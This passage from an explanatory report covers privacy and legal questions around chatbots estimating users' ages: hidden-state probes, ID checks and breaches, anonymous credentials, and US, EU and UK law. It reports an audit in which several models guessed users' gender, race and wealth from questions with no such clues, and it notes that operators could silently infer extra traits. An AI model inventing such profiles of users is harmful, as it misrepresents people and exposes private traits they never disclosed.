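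A list of accounts labeled as children's would help an advertiser who wants to target children or a criminal who wants to approach them. The list would be more dangerous if it included the children's conversations about loneliness or self-harm. ChatGPT's teen version has no ads, so the label keeps advertising away from children there, but OpenAI could change that policy.

An operator that runs an age probe could also read other traits, such as gender or education, from the same hidden states, as Chen and colleagues did. Adding a trait would take a few more lists of weights, and the user wouldn't notice.

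Training the probe also puts children's privacy at risk, because the operator or a research partner would have to store their chats together with their verified ages. Saving the hidden states instead of the text wouldn't make the collection anonymous. *Position* (2025), a paper on neglected privacy risks of language models, mentions earlier work that inferred sensitive traits from text embeddings, which, like hidden states, are lists of numbers computed from text.

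A text classifier that explains its decisions may store more than a probe does. The system by Zhang and colleagues keeps the quotations it uses as evidence, a profile of the user, and notes on the user's wants, self-descriptions, behavior, and times for school, work or regular chats. A child could dispute a quotation more easily than a score of 0.90, and a human reviewer could check the quotation. But the record also describes a child's state of mind and daily routine, so the operator has good reason to delete it once the time for an appeal has passed.

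### Inferring private facts from ordinary text

Privacy researchers call this kind of guess *attribute inference*. *Position* summarises 2024 work by Staab and colleagues, which showed that language models could work out people's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation with no direct identifiers. *Position* found that only 5.8 percent of the published research it counted dealt with such indirect inference.

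Users have trouble preventing models from inferring private facts about them. *Beyond PII* (2025), a study of how people try to limit these inferences, reports that users sometimes remove sensitive details from their messages, but the work is tedious and they miss things. Deleting names and addresses also leaves in clues such as the mention of a chemistry test. Even one message may reveal something, and *InferPriv* (2026) tests this by showing a model a single outgoing message and asking for up to three guesses at a private fact about the writer.

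Neplenbroek et al. and Zaman et al. both found that age was much harder to infer from real conversations. Low accuracy reduces the risk of exposing a user's true age but raises the risk of attaching a wrong age to the account.

A 2025 audit shows how readily some models invent traits. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, gave 18 models 212 questions that contained no demographic clues, such as what to know before going on a cruise. They asked each model to infer the writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, education, and urban or rural location. The right response was to decline, so the researchers measured

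response rate = questions for which the model named a trait / all questions

GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed users' demographic traits nearly 100 percent of the time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The models mostly guessed that users were male, white, urban, well-off and highly educated. One model reasoned that a person asking about a cruise was probably female because she was planning ahead.

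The audit didn't cover age, and its prompt asked for a guess, so it doesn't show that chatbots form such profiles unprompted. The models it tested are also old. Still, the audit's lesson applies to age probes without a "no information" group, which must output an age even when a message contains no evidence of one. Panda and colleagues found that instructing the chatbots in the audit to decline when they lacked evidence helped a great deal.

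People don't always mind being profiled. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users judged 215 inferences that software had drawn from their chat histories. They were more curious than distressed, although most were uncomfortable with at least one inference, either because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to know or use it. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but much less so with advertisers and outside apps. The sample is small, and the participants saw the inferences made about them, whereas users wouldn't see a hidden age score.

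### Limits on keeping and using the score

An operator could delete the score when a conversation ends. A misflagged adult would start the next day without the flag, and the operator would keep no lasting list of probable children. But the 15-year-old could escape the restrictions by opening a new chat. A compromise is to store only the age group, with an expiry date, and not use it for advertising or other purposes.

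The operator could also show users the estimate. Chen and colleagues' interface displayed each trait with a confidence percentage, starting at "unknown", and updated it during the chat. Participants appreciated seeing this and felt more in control. In a child-safety system, however, a live score would let a teenager test which phrases make her look older. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can see in their settings whether the company treats them as under 18, but not the score or the evidence behind it.

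Letting users correct the estimate creates a similar conflict. In Chen and colleagues' interface, users could set a trait to the value they wanted. An age gate that allowed this would be no stronger than self-declaration. An operator could let anyone switch to the teen version but require evidence to switch to the adult version.

OpenAI requires such evidence. Where available, its check through Persona is also the main way to opt out of age prediction, so a user who objects to the prediction may have to accept another kind of data collection. Users can also object by email, which may be the only option for a 15-year-old because the help page describes verification as a step for adults.

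### Who receives the data from an external check?

The table shows how the companies describe their own checks. The Claude entries come from Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, which covers identity checks in general, and from Anthropic's page on app-store signals. The Yoti entry comes from Yoti's *Data Privacy*.

| Check | Data the checker holds | What the chatbot or other service gets | Stated time limit |
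|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, through Persona | Selfie, government ID or both | A date of birth or an age prediction | Persona deletes the selfie or ID within 7 days |
| Claude, through Persona | Government ID and sometimes a selfie | Access to the records on Persona's platform, but no copies of the images | None given |
| Yoti | Depends on the method | "Over" or "under", or an age in years | Yoti deletes personal information after the check |
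| App-store signal to Claude | The age information in the Apple or Google account | That the user is under 18 | None given |

Persona holds the images in the first two cases, but Anthropic sets the rules for how Persona uses Claude users' data and how long it keeps them. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that Anthropic promises in its policy to keep personal data only as long as reasonably necessary, but sets no period for documents, selfies or facial geometry templates, which are sets of measurements of a face. People can't change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password.

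A date of birth reveals far more about a user than a yes or no to whether they are over 18. If a service has a billion users and 90 percent are adults, "over 18" places someone in a group of 900 million. If the users' birth dates are spread evenly over 25,000 days, an exact date narrows the group to 40,000, and adding a home town could narrow it to one or two. OpenAI has a reason to store a minor's birth date, because it needs to know when she turns 18, but for an adult it would be enough to store the yes.

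Face scans may also send more data than users expect. *LGBT Q&A*, a guide to British age checks from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explains that most outside services upload the user's photo to their own servers. It advises users to ask whether the age-checking company learns which site they want to visit and keeps that information to build a profile. Software that estimates age on the phone, like Privately's, can avoid the upload.

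App-store signals reveal little to the operator, but errors in them are hard to correct because Anthropic can't see or change the age record behind the signal. An adult whose account has the wrong age has to contact Apple or Google, or the relative who set up the account.

### Breaches

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into the systems of 5CA, a company that handled some of its customer service. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). The hackers, who wanted a ransom from Discord, may also have obtained names, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff. They claimed to have more than two million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*.

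5CA used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. A company can therefore run a careful automated check and still expose people through its appeals process. An operator that predicts age from conversations faces the same risk if adults wrongly flagged as minors have to send in documents.

In September 2026, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported a much larger breach. A criminal service was selling scans of American and Canadian driving licences, and claimed to have more than 153 million of them. A blank search returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each, or about 170 million records, which fits the sellers' total for all document types. The news site's founder, Brian Krebs, found his own licence there, along with those of nine friends and relatives. The dates on the scans matched their travels, and several had rented cars from Hertz.

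IDScan is an identity-checking company whose listed customers include Hertz. Smalley (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* that the company confirmed a breach of its cloud storage but not the number of people affected. The FBI has opened an inquiry.

The scans that Krebs traced seem to come from in-person checks at places such as rental counters, not from online age checks, but online checks collect the same kinds of documents. A researcher told Krebs that criminals could use the stolen documents to open lines of credit, and that the documents could expose people hiding from a violent partner.

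Early deletion limits what a thief can take in one visit, but not what he can copy over a long period:

scans exposed = scans per day × (days kept + days the thief has access)

IDScan advertises more than 21 million checks a month, or about 700,000 a day. If it stored every scan for seven days, a thief who copied everything once would get about 4.9 million scans. The sellers claimed to have been copying new data for over a year. In 365 days, they could have collected about 260 million scans, including repeat scans of some people, even with the seven-day limit.

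### Proving "over 18" without a name

The reusable credentials described earlier can hide a user's name, but a plain digital signature still works like a serial number. If a woman shows the same signed statement to a chatbot and a dating app, the two companies can compare signatures and learn that they share a customer. The issuer can also recognise the statement it signed for her.

A *blind signature* prevents this matching because the issuer signs a number without seeing it. Suppose the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. All results below are remainders after division by 33.

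1. The woman's phone picks a random token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that she is over 18 and signs by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28.
3. Her phone removes the blinding number by dividing: 28 / 2 = 14.
4. The phone sends the chatbot's operator the token 5 and the signature 14. The operator computes 14³, which leaves 5. This matches the token, so the signature is valid.

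With a token *m*, a blinding number *r*, a public exponent *e* and a secret exponent *d*, the general rule is

(m · rᵉ)ᵈ / r = mᵈ

because raising *r* to the power *e* and then *d* gives *r* again. The issuer saw only the 7, while the operator sees 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they can't match them, because for practically any token some blinding number would have produced the same 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and scramble the token first, so that nobody can invent a valid pair.

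A *zero-knowledge proof* achieves a similar result with a credential that stays on the phone. The issuer signs a credential containing the woman's birth date. When a chatbot asks for her age, the phone computes a proof that she holds a credential signed by that issuer and that the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago. The operator can check the proof without learning the date or seeing the signature. The phone makes a new proof each time, so two services can't link her by comparing proofs.

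The operator still learns which issuer vouched for a user, which may reveal her country. If she collects a token from the issuer and uses it a second later, the two companies could link the visits by matching the times. Her IP address may also link them. If most adults present a credential, the accounts without one form a rough list of children.

The issuer also has to establish her age first. In *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem*, Kolas (2026) points out that the European Union's age-check app shows platforms only a cryptographic proof, but users set it up with a government ID or a similar credential. Kolas argues that hackers can still target the identity check during setup. This objection is strongest when a private company collects new copies of documents. A state that already has her birth date on file doesn't need to create another collection to issue the credential.

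Such credentials would help only if chatbot operators accepted them. Anthropic's identity check currently requires a physical document and rejects digital IDs, including mobile driving licences.

### Anonymity and intimate conversations

A passport check identifies the user, but a face scan on the phone or a blind-signed token can establish that someone is over 18 without giving the operator a name. Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that age verification "always ends up as identity verification". The difference matters for chatbots because people ask them things they wouldn't ask under their own name. A man might want to know whether his employer's accounts look fraudulent, and a teacher in a small town might want to talk about being gay. If either has to photograph a passport first, a promise to delete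 the photo may not reassure them.

Defenders of external checks can reply that a single check reveals less than continuous analysis of intimate conversations. A face scan takes a few seconds and may leave only a record that the user is over the age limit. An internal estimate uses what a user writes about school, family and health, and may do so for as long as the account exists.

The argument that a document check protects privacy is persuasive when the check replaces the analysis used to estimate age, as it does on ChatGPT. It is weaker when the operator still analyses conversations for safety, memory or advertising, because the user then hands over a document and gains little privacy. With either method, the operator usually has the text of the conversations. An age probe adds a guess about the user's age, while a document check can add a legal name, which could do more harm if it leaked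 with the conversations.

For an adult who uses a chatbot without giving a name, a temporary age score is probably less intrusive than a passport check, and a well-designed anonymous credential is less intrusive than either. Someone who already pays by card under her real name has less anonymity to lose, so she may reasonably prefer a single check to permanent profiling.

### Data-protection law

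The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Assigning an age score to an account very likely qualifies. The regulation doesn't forbid profiling children, but it calls for specific protection for them, especially when companies profile them or market to them. OpenAI launched age prediction later in the EU than elsewhere, citing regional requirements.

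The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and under its recitals such decisions shouldn't concern children. Switching off romantic roleplay may not be significant enough to count. Closing an account that someone depends on for work is more likely to count, which is another reason to have a person review such cases.

People in the EU can ask for a copy of the data a company holds on them, have errors corrected and, in many cases, object to its use. An operator there can't lawfully keep a stored age score secret just because a model produced it. But few users will ask about a score they have never heard of.

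Some laws give face data extra protection. The GDPR treats biometric data as especially sensitive when a company uses it to identify someone uniquely. This covers matching a selfie to a passport photo, but may not cover estimating an age from a face. In Illinois, companies must destroy the scans of face geometry they collect once the scans have served their purpose or within three years of their last contact with the person, whichever comes first.

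Under Britain's children's code, online services should keep profiling of children off by default unless they have a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests. Protecting a child from sexual roleplay could be such a reason. Using the same age estimate to choose her ads would need a separate justification, because data-protection law generally limits companies to using data for the purpose they collected it for.

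In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act applies to services aimed at children under 13 and to operators that actually know they are collecting data from such a child. This gives the operator of a general chatbot a reason to avoid learning users' ages, since a reliable sign that a user is 11 could trigger the duty to get a parent's consent.

Retention rules mostly don't specify a number of days. The GDPR lets companies keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires. The American children's privacy rules set a similar limit and forbid indefinite storage, and New York has its own deletion requirement. An operator may still need to show a regulator that it checked someone's age, but it can do that by keeping the result, the date and the method, without the passport photo or messages that led to the result.

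## What do American laws require of chatbot operators?

American states have taken two approaches to protecting children from chatbots. Under a *knowledge-based* law, an operator must give a user extra protection once it knows, or in some states has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Under a *check-or-protect* law, the operator must either find out each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes many existing state laws as knowledge-based. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* compares a dozen state laws.

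The two approaches give an operator opposite reasons to care about an internal age estimate. Under a purely knowledge-based law, an operator has no extra duties to the 15-year-old whose account lists an adult's birth date if that date is all it knows about her age. If it trains a probe and the probe gives her a high score, it may acquire duties that a competitor without a probe doesn't have. Under a check-or-protect law, not knowing her age doesn't excuse the operator, so it has to ask whether a probe is a lawful way to find out.

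The statutes and rules in California, New York and Colorado don't mention probes or hidden states, so how they apply to a model's internal age estimate depends on how one reads their more general wording.

### California

California's first chatbot law for children, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. If an operator knew that a user was a minor, it had to tell the user that the chatbot was an AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. The law firm ZwillGen pointed out that the statute did not explain when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor.

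California's governor signed a replacement, SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. Business groups led by the state's Chamber of Commerce had opposed an earlier version as too prescriptive, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

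Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator can determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone. An operator that determines ages must start with the age signal from the phone or app store. California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires apps to request this signal, and a developer that receives one is legally deemed to have actual knowledge of the user's age bracket. This holds "even if the developer willfully disregards the signal", according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

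A user who opens the chatbot in a browser may not have a signal. The operator must then have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor", a standard from California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general proposed rules for that standard in May 2026 and was due to finish them by the end of the year. According to Eichen and Leong, the draft allows operators to use facial analysis, government identification and cryptographic proofs, but not self-declaration or age limits in the terms of service.

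An internal estimate therefore can't replace the signal in an app. Its legal status on the web depends on the final rules, and Eichen and Leong's list of methods doesn't include predicting age from conversation. A probe also can't estimate age until the user has written something, so an operator using it as a first check would have to treat every new web user as a minor until the estimate stabilized.

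#### When the estimate contradicts the signal

An internal estimate matters more as evidence that an age signal is wrong. As enacted in 2025, the Digital Age Assurance Act makes the signal the primary indicator of a user's age. But if the developer has "internal clear and convincing information" that the user's age is different, it must rely on that information instead and may not wilfully disregard it. An estimate from the operator's own model is internal information, so whether it overrides the signal depends on whether it is clear and convincing.

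In California courts, "clear and convincing" means highly probable, a higher standard than more likely than not. In the earlier example of an account verified as an adult's, a chemistry test and a phone curfew together raised the chance that a child was typing from 1 to 63 percent, which probably falls short of that standard. An operator has much stronger evidence when a user says she is 13 and spends a week asking about middle-school homework, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers did.

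This legal threshold is far above the one we get by weighing the errors. If missing a minor is nine times as bad as misflagging an adult, an operator should restrict anyone with at least a 10 percent chance of being a minor. The exception for contradictory information would require this only when the chance was much higher. Adam's Law doesn't stop an operator from protecting more people than it must, so the company can decide whether to restrict users who fall between the two thresholds.

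#### Protecting everyone still involves age checks

The alternative of protecting everyone does not entirely avoid age checks. The protections for children include a crisis protocol and reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, praising the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. They also include default settings that turn off notifications and the use of earlier conversations, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day.

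An operator that applies these protections to everyone may change the default settings only for a user it actually knows to be an adult. A novelist who works with a chatbot all afternoon would soon reach the limit and need to show that she is an adult. A device signal that she is an adult would presumably be enough, because the state treats it as actual knowledge. A probe's finding that she is probably an adult seems too weak to meet that standard.

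Operators that admit children must also publish a general description of how they identify "a user likely to be a child" and what they do next, but they don't have to publish error rates. The word "likely" suggests that legislators expected some companies to use prediction alongside the signal. The law also requires independent audits, the first by 2029 for chatbots already on the market, though companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

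#### Dates and penalties

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main protections for children start on 1 July. The act also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and sets no later date for that deletion. On a literal reading, neither set of duties will be in force in California for those six months. Every companion chatbot must still have a protocol for suicide and self-harm during that time.

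Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting on the child's behalf, can also sue, but only over the crisis protocol, the design safeguards and the limits on what the chatbot may do, not over a poor age check alone.

It is unclear whether an operator is liable if it follows the procedure and still treats a child as an adult. The law defines a child as anyone under 18 and doesn't mention what the operator knew. If a boy used a tablet whose signal identified him as an adult, his mother could argue that he was still a child user and that the operator owed him every protection. The operator would reply that the law required it to rely on the signal. Until a court decides, operators have some reason to keep looking for children among users identified as adults.

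### New York

New York's law, S9051-B, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, so it applies to general chatbots as well as companion apps. It exempts customer-service bots and research or technical assistants if they can't respond on other topics, along with companies' internal tools.

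The law lists twelve "unsafe" features. Eight concern the chatbot's way of relating to the user:

- suggesting that it is human, alive or has emotions
- claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over the user
- giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattering the user
- asking about the user's feelings without being prompted
- using personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago
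- deceiving minors about its mechanical nature
- simulating companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation

The other four are promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation; putting engagement ahead of safety; and producing sexually explicit material.

An operator may offer these features only if the user is not a "covered minor", meaning someone the operator actually knows to be a minor, and the operator has used a permitted method to establish this. A user whose age nobody has checked therefore gets the restricted version. On a strict reading, the chatbot couldn't give a 40-year-old a personal opinion about a film before an age check.

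The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a New York business group's memo on an earlier version of the bill, objected that a duty to check ages contradicts a test based on actual knowledge. The two are compatible, because the duty stops an operator from benefiting by not checking, while the knowledge test protects an operator that checked properly and got a wrong answer. If a 17-year-old passes a permitted face scan as an adult, the operator doesn't know she is a minor and hasn't broken the law.

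#### Does a probe qualify?

An operator may check users' ages with the methods in the rules under an earlier New York law on social media feeds, or with any that the attorney general adds. To the extent such rules aren't in effect, the operator must use a "reasonable age assurance method" that reasonably guards against circumvention and keeps little data. The operator may take a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without a government ID or let the user stay anonymous to the operator.

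An internal estimate needs no ID, so it plausibly counts as one of the methods. But a girl can get around it by claiming to be 32, and an operator would have trouble persuading the attorney general that the estimate reasonably guards against that. Combining the estimate with another check would be easier to defend.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. If a probe turned out not to be a permitted method, the operator would have offered unsafe features to every New Yorker it had cleared, including adults. At one violation per user, the maximum penalty for 1,000 users would be $25 million. If the probe were a permitted method, the operator might pay nothing, even if it missed a fairly high proportion of minors.

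#### Deletion and memory

New York requires operators to delete information collected for an age check immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires them to keep it, and bars them from using it for anything else. This makes it harder to build a good probe. Researchers would need conversations from people of verified age, but an operator apparently couldn't use ages verified under this law as training labels. If it did, the attorney general could ask a court to order the destruction of the data and any algorithm trained on it.

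It is harder to tell how the deletion duty applies to a running estimate. The operator collected the girl's messages to answer them, so the duty may not cover the text, but the score exists only to determine her age. If each new message counts as a separate attempt to do so, the operator would have to delete the score every time and could never combine clues from different messages.

The ban on using old personal information could also restrict age estimation. If the chatbot's operator uses Monday's chemistry test to estimate the girl's age on Wednesday, it is arguably using a personal matter from an earlier session. The same ban could stop the chatbot from taking account of a disclosure of self-harm from the day before. Legislators presumably wanted to prevent artificial intimacy, but the text has no exception for safety. California's definition of conversational memory excludes information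 needed to keep a child safe, which makes it easier to keep an age estimate in California.

### Colorado

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, signed on 29 May 2026, protects users whom an operator knows to be minors, but it also requires every operator to estimate its users' ages. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Operators must take measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual material for known minors or simulating emotional dependence. They may not reward minors for using the chatbot more, and they must give minors and their parents tools to manage privacy settings.

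The Colorado Department of Law's consultation paper, *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), quotes a provision of the act under which an estimated age "is considered knowledge of the minor's age". Operators also may not wilfully disregard clear and convincing information about a user's age. Colorado uses "estimate" for any method of working out an age, not just face scans.

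The Colorado attorney general's office published draft rules in August that cover conversations in unusual detail. The final wording may differ, because the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 23 September as the deadline for a revised draft and 26 October as the earliest date for comments to close.

#### What counts as a method

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) set nine requirements that an age-check method must meet. The method must, among other things, be reasonably effective at finding users under 18, and the operator must test it and show that its accuracy is in line with industry rates. It can't rely solely on what users say their age is. It must include measures to detect fraud and a way to respond to reports that a user is a minor.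 The operator can't make a government ID the only option.

The draft lists four generally accepted methods: any method that satisfies the international standard ISO/IEC 27566, a cryptographic proof of age, an identity document matched to a live photo, and an assessment of the digital footprint behind a verified email address. The list isn't exhaustive, and the ISO standard recognises inferring age from other information as a type of age assurance. An estimate based on conversation could therefore qualify if it performed well enough, but given the results on real adults described earlier, an operator would struggle to show that today.

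The draft requires operators to use device signals and to treat conversations as supporting evidence of a user's age. They must reassess that age when new signals appear, including "contextual information derived through conversations". A company that checks age once and then ignores everything the user writes would not comply. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has passed a check, which would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

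The draft also bars operators from deciding that a user is not a minor on the basis of an inconclusive result. The system by Zhang and colleagues labels users as adults when it lacks evidence, so an operator that used it alone would break this rule. OpenAI's stated policy of defaulting to the teen version is consistent with the rule.

#### Ignoring the chatbot's own evidence

To decide whether an operator wilfully disregarded information, the Colorado Department of Law would consider whether the operator ignored an internal flag, such as an estimate that the user is under 18. The Department would also look at signals in the "inputs processed by the LLM". Its examples are a direct statement that the user is a minor, repeated mentions of grade levels and high-school situations, activities specific to minors, and a user who consistently takes the child's part in conversations about parents and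 children.

In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, the accounts stayed in the adult version despite messages that fit several of these examples. If a real child in Colorado sent such messages after the rules took effect, they would count against OpenAI under the August draft.

Some of the examples would also fit adults, such as a teacher using the chatbot to plan lessons. The example about playing the child in a story is better because it depends on the user's role rather than the topic. The draft lists these signals as factors to weigh, none of them decisive, so an operator could defend itself by showing that it considered the teacher's messages and found a more likely explanation.

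Colorado's device-signal law handles conflicts between the signal and other evidence of age as California's does. According to Ungovr, a site that summarises legislation, developers must treat the signal as the primary indicator of age unless they have clear and convincing information that it is wrong.

### When does a score become knowledge?

Colorado's provision is still open to dispute, because a probe produces a score rather than an age. Suppose a user's score means a 60 percent chance of being a minor, and the operator restricts only users above 80 percent. The operator could argue that it never estimated this user to be under 18. The state could answer that the user was more likely than not a minor and that the operator chose not to act. An operator would be in a better position if it had chosen its threshold in advance, tested it and recorded its reasons.

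The federal children's privacy law, COPPA, raises the same question at a younger age, because a general service needs a parent's consent only if it has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, doesn't require general services to investigate their users' ages. When it wrote the original rule in 1999, the FTC explained that an operator has actual knowledge if it learns a child's age or grade from a registration form or a worried parent, and may have it if the user answers a less direct question, such as what type of school they go to.

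A child can also volunteer her age. Under FTC staff guidance on public posts, a company may not have actual knowledge of a child's age if nobody there is aware of the post that reveals it, but may have it if the company monitors posts or a responsible employee sees that post. A chatbot operator that runs an age classifier over every message looks more like a company that monitors posts. If the classifier flags "I'm 11" and links it to an account, the operator would have difficulty claiming it didn't know.

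A hidden-state score is weaker evidence of actual knowledge, which the statute requires rather than good reason to suspect. A reading of 0.7 for "under 13" is a statistical inference, and errors near the cutoff at 13 weaken it further. But the more an operator relies on the score for its own purposes, such as choosing advertisements, the less convincingly it can argue that the score is too unreliable to trigger the parental consent requirement.

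| Law | Can the estimate be the main age check? | Does it count as supporting evidence? | Can it trigger duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law, California | Not where a device signal settles the age; on the web, it depends on the final rules | Yes, against a signal, if clear and convincing | Yes, if clear and convincing |
| S9051-B, New York | Possibly, if it guards against circumvention | The act doesn't address this | Only if it amounts to actual knowledge |
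| Chatbot Safety Act, Colorado, with the August draft rules | Possibly, if it is effective and tested | Yes, and operators must consider conversations | Yes, since an estimated age counts as knowledge |
| COPPA, federal | COPPA doesn't require general services to check | It may help to show actual knowledge | Uncertain for a score, likely for a stated age that the operator has noticed |

New York gives an operator the least reason to keep estimating a user's age after the user has passed an age check, because a high score might create a duty, while a low or middling one does not. Colorado's draft does the most to remove the advantage of not finding out a user's age, because it counts failing to find out, as well as failing to act on a flag, as evidence of wilful disregard.

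### Congress and the FTC

A federal law could make much of this detail less important. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require users of other chatbots to have an account and verify their age. As introduced, it accepts a government ID or another commercially reasonable method that reliably and accurately determines whether a user is an adult, but not a typed birth date. A model's internal age estimate would have to meet the same standard, and current evidence doesn't show that it can. The bill includes criminal fines of up to $100,000.

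President Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and asking officials to propose a federal law overriding many of them. Under the order, the proposal should leave child-safety laws alone. This gives the chatbot laws some protection from the effort to override state laws, but private parties can still challenge them in court.

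The FTC has encouraged age checks. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to supply information about their companion chatbots, including how the companies enforce age limits. In February 2026 it announced that it wouldn't enforce COPPA's consent requirement against general services that collect personal information solely to establish a user's age. To qualify, a service must meet several conditions, such as deleting the data promptly and choosing a method likely to be reasonably accurate.

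This policy suits a face scan better than a probe. A company takes the scan only to check age and can delete it afterwards. It collects a conversation to answer the user, and usually keeps it. If the company learned that the user was 11, the policy wouldn't excuse it from getting a parent's consent for the conversation itself.

### The constitutional challenges

The main constitutional objection to age checks is that they burden adults' right to read and speak. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age verification on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which a law survives if it advances an important public interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, even if a less restrictive method is available.

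The ruling rests on the principle that minors have no constitutional right to material that is obscene for them. The majority treated the burden on adults as incidental to keeping that material from minors. A law that requires an age check before sexually explicit roleplay resembles the Texas law. But New York's law also restricts opinions, flattery and questions about feelings, which minors have a right to hear from a person. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny to it, which requires the state to show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

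An opponent of mandatory ID checks could argue that a model's internal age estimate, based on the conversation, is a less restrictive alternative because most adults would never have to prove their age. The state would point to the error rates, since an estimate that misses many more minors than a document check does isn't an equally effective alternative. Probes that read the estimate more accurately could therefore weaken the legal case for requiring documents.

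In comments on Colorado's rules, NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argues that courts have repeatedly blocked age-verification laws for online services, including in its own cases in Arkansas, Mississippi and Louisiana. Those cases concern social media, where most of the speech is lawful for minors, so they may be better guides to the broad chatbot laws than *Paxton*. But the record is more mixed than NetChoice suggests, because in August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the case continued. Justice Kavanaugh nevertheless wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

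Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, in the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so that case won't produce an appellate ruling. Even if output isn't the company's speech, a user who has to show a passport before asking a question could still claim that the law burdens her own speech.

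Adam's Law borrows its standard for web users from the age-assurance part of California's social media law, which NetChoice has challenged in court. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to rule on that part because it wouldn't apply until 2027 and the attorney general hadn't yet written the rules. Neither reason will hold once the rules are final and that part takes effect. A successful challenge could also leave chatbot operators without a standard for web users.

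## What do the rules outside the United States require?

Legal duties in the United States often depend on what an operator knows about a user's age, while British rules depend more on how the operator found out. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has already rejected methods that resemble an internal age estimate. Australia and China give operators more choice, and China comes closest to requiring them to recognise children as they use a chatbot.

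### United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A companion app on which users publish characters for others to chat with falls under the Act, but a chatbot that only talks to its user may not. Covered services that allow pornography, or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from it. As enacted, the Act's age-check duties for pornography exclude text-only material, so they would cover a chatbot that generated explicit pictures but might not cover a written roleplay with a chatbot boyfriend.

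Parliament passed two laws in April 2026 that let ministers close such gaps by amending the Online Safety Act through regulations, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*. The Crime and Policing Act is meant to bring more chatbots under the rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Those rules cover material that is illegal whatever the user's age, so they don't by themselves create a need for age checks.

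The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act deals more directly with age because it lets ministers introduce age-verification requirements. The first regulations could come as late as 18 months after a government progress statement, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. DLA Piper (2026) reported that ministers promised during the debates to impose some restriction on services or features for under-16s, whatever the result of their consultation. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’* objected that chatbots would need tailored rules, and that these would complicate a law that is already too prescriptive.

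#### A probe against Ofcom's four criteria

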